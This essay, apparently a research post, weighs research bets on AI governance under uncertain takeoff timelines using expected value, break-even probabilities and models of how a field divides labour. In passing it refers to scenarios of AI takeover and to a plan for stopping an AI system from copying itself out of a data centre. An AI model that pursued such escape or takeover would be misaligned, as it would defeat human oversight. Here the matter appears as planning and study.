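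None of these numbers is very reliable. Mia describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses", Will is particularly unsure of one of his, and both think they could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first on a different day. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but doesn't change the order. Mia and Will's agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Will credits Mia with one of his arguments. Mia's values are three to five times as high as Will's, but that matters less, because comparing dates uses only the ratios between each person's own values.

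The comparison has also changed since the note appeared. In January 2026 a researcher had almost two years to prepare for the earliest date, and in December only 13 months remain. METR's report on Anthropic has made that date more probable, but a new project could now achieve less before then. A study that takes a year would have almost no leverage in that scenario, however probable it became.

### A late book and the fear of looking foolish

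Ord reduces the value of his book by a fifth to account for a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The same calculation can be used to compare other projects. If q is the chance that AI arrives too early for a slow project, and m is how many times more good the slow project would do than the quick alternative if it finished in time, the slow project is better when (1 − q) × m > 1. This means m has to exceed 1.25 when q is 20%, and 2 when q is 50%. Ord thinks tenfold differences between a person's long-term and short-term options are not especially rare. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after adjusting for the chance that AI arrives first.

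The test leaves out leverage, the other half of the argument for short timelines. In his comment, Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research within five years, but his advice also rests on leverage. He thinks short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, and that work aimed at them remains fairly useful if AI takes longer. Ord accepted most of this and conceded that he had perhaps concentrated too much on the discount for late arrival. If neglect makes quick work today three times as valuable as the simple comparison assumes, a slow project with a 20% chance of coming too late needs an m above 3.75, so a tenfold project still passes the test but a threefold one doesn't.

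Ord's remaining objection is that advice based on leverage applies only to some people. A safety researcher who does useful work now should continue, while an official with an even chance of reaching a senior post on AI by 2035 may do more good by working toward that post. This fits the difference between researchers and funders in Forethought's note, since leverage depends on the person as well as the scenario.

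He also suspects that fear of regret distorts people's choices. If he finished his manuscript after three and a half years and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it, he would feel dreadful. But he says in the 80,000 Hours interview that no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by whether they might feel like a "chump". How bad a failure would feel doesn't show how likely it is, or how much good the project would do if it succeeded.

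The feeling is different from the technical regret behind the minimax regret rule. Weighted by probability, technical regret ranks projects exactly as expected value does. Of the three projects in the table, the protocol has the lowest average regret, at 3.9, compared with 5.0 for the inspectorate and 5.8 for the reporting study, so it comes first again. People are misled when they attend to only one of the regrets. Ord can easily imagine the wasted manuscript, but it is harder to picture the book he never wrote in a world where there was time for it. His point supports both an author who gambles on a late arrival and a researcher who spends two years on a protocol that nobody ends up needing.

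### Probabilities without foundations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a guide to policy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept two ways of grounding a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate from the rules of the game. For AI risk, there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so its probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, since restricting access to AI might prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely. They add that people with different values will weigh the same outcome differently.

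Recent history supports their view that these judgements are unstable. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that expectations of very early AI had spread through the field at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that forecasts had then shifted to later dates than before those models appeared. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A researcher who recalculated expected value after each shift would have abandoned two projects within two years without finishing either.

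Another difficulty is which probability to use. Many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, estimate when AI could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down, but Ord argues that most plans depend on when it will arrive. Someone who gives a 50% chance to an early date if there is no slowdown, and a one-in-five chance to a deliberate delay past that date, would use 40% in the expected-value calculation. The gap is larger for anyone whose own research is meant to bring about the delay.

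But a researcher can't avoid the judgement by not writing down a number. Choosing the reporting study over the protocol implies that a fast takeoff is too unlikely to justify the protocol. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but they call their own forecast the median outcome, which is also a claim about probability. The decision may also require little precision, as on the Colorado River. With the values in the table, a researcher needs to know only whether the chance of a fast takeoff is above or below 21%. If the plausible range runs from 2% to 50%, the calculation can't settle the choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds.

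Their argument is also strongest when a government would use such a number to restrict people's freedom, because those people can reasonably ask for a justification. A researcher who bets two years of work on a private guess imposes nothing on anyone. Uncertainty about whether the work would help or harm is harder to dismiss, because a protocol that makes a crisis worse is a bad bet however likely the crisis is.

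### Comfortable assumptions and worst cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to this approach. In *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* (2022), he warned against conditioning on comfortable improbabilities, where someone who finds the situation hopeless assumes something unlikely that would give their work a chance, then plans for the world in which it is true. He thinks that people seldom stop at one such assumption, and that after several they are preparing for a world that has almost no connection with the real one.

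Suppose that, to deliver its 20 units in a fast takeoff, the protocol also needs a leading developer within the government's reach, an official willing to give the order and a company unable to evade it. If each condition has an even chance of holding, the protocol is worth 2.5 units in a fast takeoff, and its expected value falls from 5.9 to about 1.5, well below the reporting study's 4.

This is a warning about careless calculation, and a defender of expected value can accept it by counting every assumption. But looking for high leverage makes it tempting to leave some out. A scenario offers a researcher high leverage if their particular work would make a difference in it, so they are partly looking for scenarios in which their own skills matter. A lawyer, for example, will tend to find scenarios in which a statute could prevent disaster. These scenarios are also more comfortable to imagine.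 Even a fast takeoff is less frightening if an official reads the protocol in time.

Another way to choose the scenario is to prepare for the one with the highest stakes. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, open with events that upended the plans of three American presidents: the September 11 attacks for George W. Bush, the Arab revolutions for Barack Obama and Russia's invasion of Ukraine for Joe Biden. They argue that officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms the events might take. They want leaders to prepare for the most challenging forms of AI progress, expected or not, because some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

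Planning for the worst scenario is sensible for a government, which has many planners and can keep plans that it never uses. It is a poor rule for choosing research, because how bad a scenario is differs from how much anyone can do about it. If a takeoff were so fast that no order could arrive in time, the protocol would make no difference, however high the stakes. In Forethought's estimates, both estimators also find that preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less than preventing one in 2035, because the future that it would save is more likely to go wrong for other reasons. Officials can also disagree about which scenario is worst. Those who most fear a Chinese lead would speed up American laboratories, while those who most fear losing control of the systems would slow them down.

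### What the AI Futures Project's playbook delivered

The AI Futures Project has tried to show what a deep bet can produce. In October 2025, its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announced a scenario of how the US government should act during takeoff, with a "policy playbook" arguing for its recommendations. Two months later, Nick Marsh wrote a guest post for the group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, that most of its staff tentatively agreed with. He called near-term AI policy confusing apart from two recommendations and promised a much fuller "positive vision" in a couple of months.

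It took about seven. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. SmarterX, a company that reports on AI for businesses, describes it as a 90-page scenario that argues for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a road map that sets out the best course of action the group could devise and what would happen if people took it. In August the AI Futures Project separately published its domestic proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, subtitled "Tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation", and on September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

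Unlike a general call to prepare, Plan A commits to one central measure and a date, both of which critics can attack. The group earlier found that a pause would need verification technology that didn't yet exist, which is the kind of result that studying one scenario in depth is supposed to produce. But a story about what happens after governments adopt a plan tests only whether the plan would work. The expected value also depends on the probability that governments adopt it, just as it depends on the probability of the scenario. If the group's November forecast is right, governments have about a year to reach the deal.

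Working out one scenario in depth also seems to take a long time. The team had already written one famous scenario, but it needed nine months for the next. The day after publishing it, Thomas Larsen posted suggestions for the large amount of work still to do. The Institute for Progress published its 23 low-regret recommendations in the same August that the group called its domestic proposals tentative. Nobody has measured which group's work did more to change what Congress does.

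## What one-scenario research is worth when its premise is false

According to the earlier table, the emergency protocol has a 75% chance of preparing for a fast takeoff that doesn't come. How bad a bet that is depends on the protocol's residual value, which is what the work is still worth if its premise is false. Residual value can be positive if the author learned something useful while writing the protocol, or negative if a government adopted a measure that does harm in the scenario that occurs.

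### The break-even probability

Let V be the value of one-scenario research if its premise holds, S its residual value if the premise fails, and p the probability that it holds. The expected value of the research is pV + (1 − p)S. If a robust project is worth R either way, the bet is better when pV + (1 − p)S > R. Subtracting S from both sides gives p(V − S) > R − S, so the bet wins when

p > (R − S)/(V − S).

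By betting, the researcher loses R − S if the premise is false and gains V − R if it is true. These amounts add up to V − S, so the threshold is the loss divided by V − S. The table shows the threshold for a bet with V = 20 and a robust alternative with R = 4.

| Residual value S | Loss if the premise is false | Gain if it is true | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
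| −5 | 9 | 16 | 36% |

A researcher who gives the premise a 25% chance should take the bet if S is 2 or 0 and refuse it if S is −5. Much deeper work can make up for a harmful residual value. With S = −5, the research would have to be worth 40 instead of 20 in its own scenario to bring the threshold back down to 20%. With S = 2, research worth only 12 would already have that threshold. Critics who argue that one-scenario research goes deeper are making a claim about V, but a few units of S can matter as much as doubling V.

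In the earlier table, the protocol is worth 2 in the middle scenario and nothing in the slow one. If those scenarios stay in a three-to-two proportion, it is worth 1.2 on average when takeoff isn't fast. Compared with the reporting study alone, it breaks even at about a 15% chance of fast takeoff. The previous section's threshold was higher, at 21%, because the planned inspectorate is worth more than the reporting study when takeoff isn't fast.

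### What survives a false premise

Researchers keep their skills when a premise fails. Forethought's note on leverage argues that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Someone who had spent a year on the protocol would know how companies run large training jobs and which officials have authority over them, and much of that knowledge would help with the reporting study.

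This kind of residual value is easy to overstate, because if AI arrives late, many other people will have had time to learn the same things. In the note's own forecast, governments and philanthropists will by then be spending much more on the risk of an AI takeover, so a head start in 2026 may add little to what a large field knows in 2040.

Some lessons from studying one scenario also hold in others. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in their Brookings Institution paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It revealed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities came into conflict over policy. Both problems would matter in any large epidemic, even a natural one. Tabletop exercises about AI, in which each participant plays a government or a company and pursues its interests, can be useful in the same way. Organisers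 can also rerun them with a later date or a slower takeoff.

The error in a detailed forecast can itself be useful if readers can measure it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many numbers that readers could later check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked them and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project reported that in August Kokotajlo used an updated figure of 75% as one of several ways to estimate when AI would automate coding, and that the result agreed with the others.

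A premise about a date can be false but nearly right. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the American president and the leading companies would probably be the same as today. A plan written for 2027 would lose little value if the date slipped to 2028, but it would lose more if the date slipped past January 2029 and a new administration had to carry out the plan. Using a forecast Kokotajlo made before his group's November revision, Ord calculated a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current presidential term and 35% in the next. At 28%, a plan that only the current administration could use would be worth writing if its residual value were zero, but not if it were −5.

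How much of the research remains useful also depends on how easily its author can revise it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, Lifland says that the team could adjust its computing forecasts without changing much else in the story. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. Similarly, a research protocol whose deadlines are separate from its list of officials would be easier to adapt than one whose every step depends on the speed of takeoff.

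### When a bet does damage

One-scenario research whose premise is false usually has negative value only if somebody acts on it. A protocol that no government adopts wastes its author's time but hurts nobody else. A more persuasive author does more good if the premise is true and more harm if it is false.

Montgomery and Nelson take a Cold War example from the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Kanwisher argues that planning for it led the military to put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and to design its decision-making for speed, which made an accidental launch more likely.

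The emergency protocol could go wrong in the same way. To speed up the decision, its last amendment in the earlier worked example authorised the official in advance. If takeoff is slow, there is time to consult, and advance authorisation would mainly create opportunities to halt a harmless training run after a false alarm.

Ord's example is American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. If transformative AI arrives soon, the controls may keep China behind during the years that matter. If it arrives in 2035, they will have given Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own chip industry and, by Ord's count, 13 years to improve it. He writes that the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was thinking of shorter timelines.

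Suppose, for illustration, that the controls are worth 10 if AI arrives within five years and −5 if it arrives later, compared with having no controls. They are then worth having only if the chance of early arrival is above 5/15, or about 33%. Ord gives about a 20% chance to transformative AI within five years, so on these figures he should oppose the controls. Kokotajlo, whose median for a similar milestone was 2030 even before the latest revision, should support them. They could disagree about the policy even if they agreed about all its effects. Ord should support the controls too if the harm in the late scenario were below 2.5. A government can't reliably limit that harm by lifting the controls once early arrival looks unlikely, because the factories may already exist by then.

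In 2026, only about four years into Ord's thirteen, it was still unclear whether the controls had backfired. In a January note, Forethought still treated a fully domestic Chinese chip supply chain as something that China might achieve by 2035. In August, the AI Futures Project thought 12% remained a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, but admitted that it had no good sense of the true figure. That share would include foreign chips, so it is weak evidence about Chinese factories. The group had also predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give heavy priority to acquiring computing power, and it conceded that this prediction had apparently failed. None of this measures China's chip industry, and it can't yet settle the sign of S.

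Other bets on a dangerous future can do harm if the future is ordinary. Bans on open models, for example, might concentrate the market. Montgomery and Nelson describe an extreme form of the mistake, the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a 1% chance that a threat is real as a certainty. They connect it with American policy towards Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. With R = 4 and a residual value of zero, a bet on a 1% premise has a higher expected value than R only if V is above 400. If the policy does harm when the threat is imaginary, making the residual value −5, V must be above 895.

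### The year in the title

A forecast can also damage its authors' reputation. Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people read it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. Such complaints might also make the warnings of others who work on AI risk seem discredited.

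None of the scenario's three main authors had 2027 as their median forecast when they published it. According to a footnote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their medians for AI at the level of top humans in April 2025 were 2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland and 2031 for Larsen. By November 2025, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began, and at publication the group still considered 2027 the most likely single year. In November 2025, they added a note to the foreword explaining the difference between that year and their medians.

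The note didn't prevent bad press. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, says that several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. It says some also implied that the forecasters were once confident about 2027. The post also lists their earlier forecasts. Kokotajlo's implied median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 later that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The change during 2025 was small compared with those revisions.

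Then the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, and they moved slightly earlier again in August. The November revision by Lifland and colleagues went much further, putting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The highest chance any of them gave that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 was 65%, so at least one of them must have a median no later than 2027, earlier than any of the three had at publication. The group had not made explicit until August that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

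The group's reputation is at greater risk now than it was in 2025. If 2027 had passed quietly under the old forecasts, the group could have rightly defended itself by citing its medians. After November's post, a quiet 2027 without a deliberate slowdown would count as a failure. But if the forecast proves correct, the damage Ord fears will not happen, and the people who dismissed the scenario in January will have to explain why they did.

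A researcher can include this loss in S. As an invented example, suppose fifty other projects, each worth 4, lose 2% of their value because officials have stopped listening to anyone who warns about AI. The total loss of 4 raises the break-even probability from 20% to 33%. Naming a year may also raise V, because Lifland says that a concrete scenario feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument does.

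### Why authors misjudge the odds

Errors in p matter as much as errors in S, and people who write detailed scenarios have a particular reason to get p wrong. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* attributes this to the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events that are easy to imagine as more likely. Someone who has spent months writing out one future can imagine it much more easily than futures nobody has written. Readers have a related problem, which Montgomery and Nelson describe as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge A and B together to be more likely than A alone. That is impossible, but a story with more events often seems more convincing.

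Each added premise also lowers the chance that all of them are true, just as extra conditions cut the protocol's value in the previous section. Five independent premises that each have a 70% chance of being true have only a 17% chance of all being true. A researcher who checks them one by one will find each quite likely and may never notice that their combined probability is below a threshold of 20%. If the premises tend to be true together, the problem is smaller but rarely disappears.

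Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a likely story either. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. The chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%, but a writer who always chooses the more probable outcome will never include one, so the story will be too calm. Lifland thinks the team probably should have put more strange events into *AI 2027*, even though critics could then have criticized each one.

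However, research doesn't depend on every detail of the scenario that inspired it. The team had to give its fictional AI systems specific goals, and Lifland recalls giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. A plan for stopping a system from copying itself out of a data centre would work about as well if the system had different goals. The relevant p is the joint probability of the premises that the research needs, which can be many times higher than the probability of the whole story. A scenario doesn't show which premises those are, but a footnote in *Scenario Scrutiny* suggests a way to find out. Researchers describe a future in which their proposal makes a difference, then ask how much they had to change their default picture of the future to get there.

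People can also overcorrect for the bias toward their own story. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group then inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. Most of the forecasters Todd scored had made the same kind of error. He reckons that anyone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

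Montgomery and Nelson recommended in 2020 that scenarios avoid heroic assumptions, including machine learning methods that didn't yet exist. A planner who followed that advice would have excluded the reasoning models that shortened many forecasts at the start of 2025.

Because p can be wrong in either direction, a bet with a comfortable margin is safer than one close to its threshold. Suppose a researcher estimates p at 30% and later decides that the scenario's vividness had doubled the estimate. At 15%, the bet still wins if S is 2 but loses if S is 0. A positive residual value partly protects against both overconfidence and bad luck.

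### The premises of robust research

Defenders of one-scenario research can reply that robust research has premises too but leaves them unstated. *Scenario Scrutiny* gives the example of retraining programmes for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which only work if there are enough jobs that AI can't do. The programmes may seem sensible in any future because displaced workers found new kinds of work after earlier waves of automation. But if AI automated all office work and automated researchers then solved robotics, the retrained workers would lose their new jobs as well. Similarly, a proposal for an international agreement may assume that countries won't look for ways to break out of it.

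Even a careful statement of common ground can rest on a doubtful premise. In Asterisk's essay, both camps agreed that until AI matches top humans at nearly everything, automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only modestly, because the other parts would hold it back. METR estimates a speed-up of about 2x at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with that premise, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. The essay's proposals for auditing and disclosure still hold if the premise is false, but a government that relied on it might have thought it had more time to carry them out.

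The reporting study needs an office with enough staff to read the reports and enough authority to respond. If there is a 70% chance that such an office will exist, and the study is worthless without one, R falls from 4 to 2.8. The protocol's break-even probability, assuming a residual value of zero, then falls from 20% to 14%. But if the protocol needs the same office, its value also falls by 30% and the break-even probability returns to 20%, because a premise that both projects need equally doesn't affect the comparison between them.

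The reply therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The premise that some government office will be able to act on a report is far more probable than the premise that takeoff will be fast, which is why the reporting study counts as robust. The better complaint is that nobody checks an unwritten premise. By August 2026 the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI projects, so *AI 2027* could be seen, and acknowledged, to be wrong on that point. A general recommendation to retrain workers sets no date by which anyone could notice that its premise had failed.

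## Should each researcher hedge, or only the field?

The break-even test leaves out other people's work on AI governance, but a colleague may already be preparing for the future in which a researcher's premise turns out false. Toby Ord therefore argued, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that governments and AI safety organisations should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but that individuals need not each hedge against all of them. He thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain while everyone else makes the same bet.

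This is more definite than his essay for Forethought, where he mentioned two ways to hedge against early AI (shifting the whole portfolio or shifting one's own contribution to it) without choosing between them.

Ord's example is a town near a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it plans only for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The town needs both, and its mayor can't use the experts' disagreement to justify picking the more convenient date.

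The mayor is responsible for the whole town, so the example shows only that somebody must do each job. Giving the jobs to different people makes sense if one person would do both badly, as an engineer might if they spent half the week planning bus routes. The argument for specialists therefore depends on how much a second person adds to a job somebody is already doing, and how much people lose by dividing their time.

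### Three people and three projects

In the earlier payoff table, the reporting study (A) has an expected value of 4, the emergency protocol for a fast takeoff (B) 5.9 and the plan for an inspectorate (C) 4.8, so one researcher working alone should choose B. Suppose that a second person on the same project adds half as much as the first, and a third person adds one-third as much as the first, because they partly repeat each other's work and the most useful questions are answered first. The table below shows what three people would produce.

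| Staffing | Fast takeoff | Middle | Slow takeoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three on A | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| All three on B | 36.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 10.8 |
| All three on C | 0 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| One on each | 24 | 10 | 14 | 14.7 |

With three people, the best arrangement is one on each project. With only two, it is one on B and one on C, for a total of 10.7. A third person adds 4 by working on A, the robust project, but would add only 2.95 as the second person on B or 2.4 as the second on C.

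The researchers in this example aren't averse to risk. They spread out because a second person on the best project adds less than a first person on the next best. Spreading out also raises the worst-case output, though they didn't aim for that. Three people on A produce 7.3 in every scenario, while one on each project produces at least 10. Similarly, one person on B and one on C, which are opposite bets, dominate two people on the safe project, A. The opposite bets produce 20 in a fast takeoff, 6 in the middle scenario and 10 in a slow takeoff, while two people on A produce 6 in every scenario.

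The discount for extra people is invented, but the conclusion holds for a range of values. The second person should choose C over B if a second person on B would add less than 81% as much as the first. The third should choose A if that figure is below 68%. If extra people added as much as the first, all three should work on B, for an expected value of 17.7, and the whole field would be preparing for a takeoff that its members think has a one in four chance of happening.

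If the discount continues, so that the hundredth person on a project adds a hundredth as much as the first, a large field should divide its researchers in proportion to the projects' expected values. Of 100 people, about 40 would work on the protocol, 33 on the inspectorate and 27 on the reporting study. The reporting study, which is the robust project, has the lowest expected value for a lone researcher, but more than a quarter of the field should still work on it.

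News about AI should then lead some people to switch projects, but no project should lose everyone. If the probability of a fast takeoff rose from 25% to 50%, and the other two scenarios stayed in a three-to-two ratio, B's share would rise from 40% to 60%.

This also makes the disagreement between Ord and Ryan Greenblatt look smaller. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt addressed his advice about short timelines to most people, which he restated in a footnote as most of the labour supply, weighted by quality. His advice is therefore about how the field divides its labour. He might want 80% of the field's talent working on short timelines and Ord perhaps half, but neither position requires individuals to split their own time that way.

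### What a person loses by dividing their time

In the staffing example, each person works on one project, but they could all split their time equally among the three. To isolate the effect of splitting, suppose there is no discount for extra people, so everyone's contributions add up. Suppose also that a person's contribution to a project is proportional to their effort on it raised to the power k. If k is 1, a third of the effort yields a third of the value. If k is 2, it yields only a ninth, because most of the value comes late, after a researcher has mastered the subject. If k is 1/2, it yields 58%, because the early work is the most productive.

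| k | Value from a third of the effort | Three specialists, one on each | Three people who each split their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 33% | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 1/2 | 58% | 14.7 | 25.5 |

The formula for the last column is 3 × (1/3)^k × 14.7. Hedging by individuals produces more value than putting one specialist on each project only if k is below 1. Without the discount, though, the field's best use of specialists is to put all three on B, for 17.7. Individuals should hedge only if they can beat that, which requires a third of a person's time to yield more than 40% of a project's value (k below about 0.83).

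Splitting one's time is also different from doing robust research. If k is 2, a researcher who divides their time equally among the projects produces 2.7 in a fast takeoff, 1.1 in the middle scenario and 1.6 in a slow one. The reporting study yields 4 in all three. In a subject where depth matters, a researcher who wants to be useful whatever happens should find one project that would be useful in many futures and do it thoroughly.

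The ecologist Richard Levins studied this problem in 1962, when he asked when a species that faces two environments, or eats two kinds of food, should be equally good at both. He used a graph called the fitness set, which shows how well each possible type of animal would do in each environment. If getting better at one thing makes an animal only slightly worse at the other, the outer edge of the set bulges outwards and the generalist does best. If it makes the animal much worse, the edge curves inwards and both kinds of specialist do better than the generalist. Similarly, a plot of a researcher's output on B against their output on C bulges outwards when k is below 1 and curves inwards when k is above 1.

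Biology also suggests a possible objection to judging the field by its average. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes variation that affects individuals separately from variation that affects a whole population at once. In the first case, the population grows according to the ordinary average of its members' success. In the second, its long-term growth follows the geometric mean, which multiplies results instead of adding them, so one generation with no offspring means extinction. The speed of takeoff will affect every researcher at once. By the geometric mean, three people on B are worth nothing, because their work is worthless in a slow takeoff, while three people on A are worth 7.3. One specialist on each project is worth 13.8, the best of the four arrangements in the staffing table even by this stricter standard. It isn't clear that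 the standard applies, since a takeoff happens once and research doesn't reproduce over generations as a population does.

The larger uncertainty is the value of k in AI governance. An anecdote from Ord suggests that k is high for at least one subject, how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a treaty. During the Cold War, the superpowers wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people arrive at such ideas only after long thought, whereas many who now dismiss verification as impossible have thought about it for less than a day. If he is right, the first eight hours of work on verification may produce a wrong answer, which is worse than no answer. k is probably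 lower for a comparison of existing reporting laws in several countries, since a competent lawyer might find most of the useful points in a few weeks.

### How scientists divide their labour

The staffing example resembles an older argument in the philosophy of science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs, so they all rationally choose them. They never find the structure, because in this case only model-building would have worked.

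Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that the method succeeds when n people use it. In the simplest case this is p(1 − e^(−cn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and c measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. He assumes that at most one of the two methods can work. With N people, the group does best if (cN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2c of them use the more promising method, where p₁ is that method's p and p₂ is the other's. The group does better to divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than cN, which is more likely when the group is large, extra people help quickly, or the methods are about equally promising.

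Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for the photographs and 0.3 for the models, and c is 0.2. If everyone uses the photographs, the chance of success is 59%. If 12 use the photographs and 8 use the models, it is 79%. The first four chemists to arrive add most by choosing the photographs, but the fifth adds more by starting on the models, although they are only half as promising.

The result is different if a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers an S-shaped return function, in which the first few people achieve little, then progress speeds up and levels off once the method is fully staffed. If the whole group is too small to fully staff even one method, everyone should use the better one. For example, if full staffing takes 30 people and only 20 are available, the chance of success is 44% with all of them on the photographs and 23% with ten on each method.

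This is a serious objection to spreading a small field over many scenarios, because the staffing example assumed that the first person on a project is the most valuable. That is plausible for a memo on reporting duties. But technology for verifying a treaty needs engineers, chip designers, lawyers and diplomats, and a tenth of the necessary team may achieve nothing. A field that gave one person to every scenario could cover them all without producing a usable result in any.

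Kitcher separates believing a theory from working on it. A scientist who cares only about having true beliefs has little reason to work on the less probable theory. Working on it becomes reasonable once the scientist considers what others are doing and wants the whole community to succeed. His example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had seemingly rigorous arguments against it. Likewise, a researcher can write the emergency protocol while thinking that a fast takeoff has only a 25% chance, so colleagues would be wrong to read the protocol as a forecast.

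His model of rival theories also shows when a group should not divide. In the model, unanimous work on the true theory brings a gain of u₁, and unanimous work on the false one brings an equal loss. A divided group that settles the question gains a smaller amount, u₂. If p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, dividing is better when p × u₂ exceeds (q₁ − q₂) × u₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories. With p at 0.5 and odds of 55 to 45, the group should divide as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. With the same p and odds of 75 to 25, it should never divide.

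By that test, nobody would work on a fast takeoff that had a 25% chance of happening. The staffing example gives a different result mainly because it allows for leverage. Kitcher's two theories are equally valuable if true, but the protocol is worth 20 in a fast takeoff and the inspectorate only 10 in a slow one. His inequality also gives a reason to be wary of urgency, since placing a high value on acting at once raises u₁ relative to u₂ and favours concentration.

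Kitcher also asked how to get people to spread out across methods. If the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will prefer the less crowded method because they would have fewer rivals. In the example with 20 chemists, 15 end up working on photographs and 5 on models, which raises the group's chance of success from 59% to 76%, close to the best possible 79%. This can fail when the less popular method needs a critical mass, because one chemist who switches alone can't make it work. A laboratory director who moves a whole team at once may succeed.

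Michael Strevens developed a related account in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were close behind. Strevens explains this as a way of distributing effort among research programmes for society's benefit, and it works well where repeating a discovery adds little. AI governance fits this only in part. A second paper that independently recommends a 72-hour reporting deadline may add no knowledge, but it may persuade a legislator who distrusted the first. Researchers who want to influence policy therefore have some reason to repeat each other, and a second researcher's work may lose less of its value than it would in chemistry.

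The philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both models because the scientists in them know too much, including how colleagues have distributed themselves and how each project would respond to extra people. Weisberg prefers to picture research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring. This seems closer to AI governance, where nobody knew in advance that studying a pause would reveal a shortage of verification technology. The criticism also applies to the staffing example, in which the third person needs to know that the other two have chosen B and C. A researcher without a rough idea of what others in the field are working on can only guess whether they will cover the remaining scenarios.

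### Commitment by some and flexibility by others

Companies face a similar problem, as the consultant Michael Raynor described in *The Strategy Paradox* (2007). A strategy that could succeed spectacularly requires early commitments, such as factories and technical standards, that suit one future but make the strategy fail badly in another. Companies that avoid commitment survive more often but do only moderately well. One of Raynor's examples is Sony's Betamax video recorder, which he treats as a well-planned product whose assumptions about the market turned out wrong.

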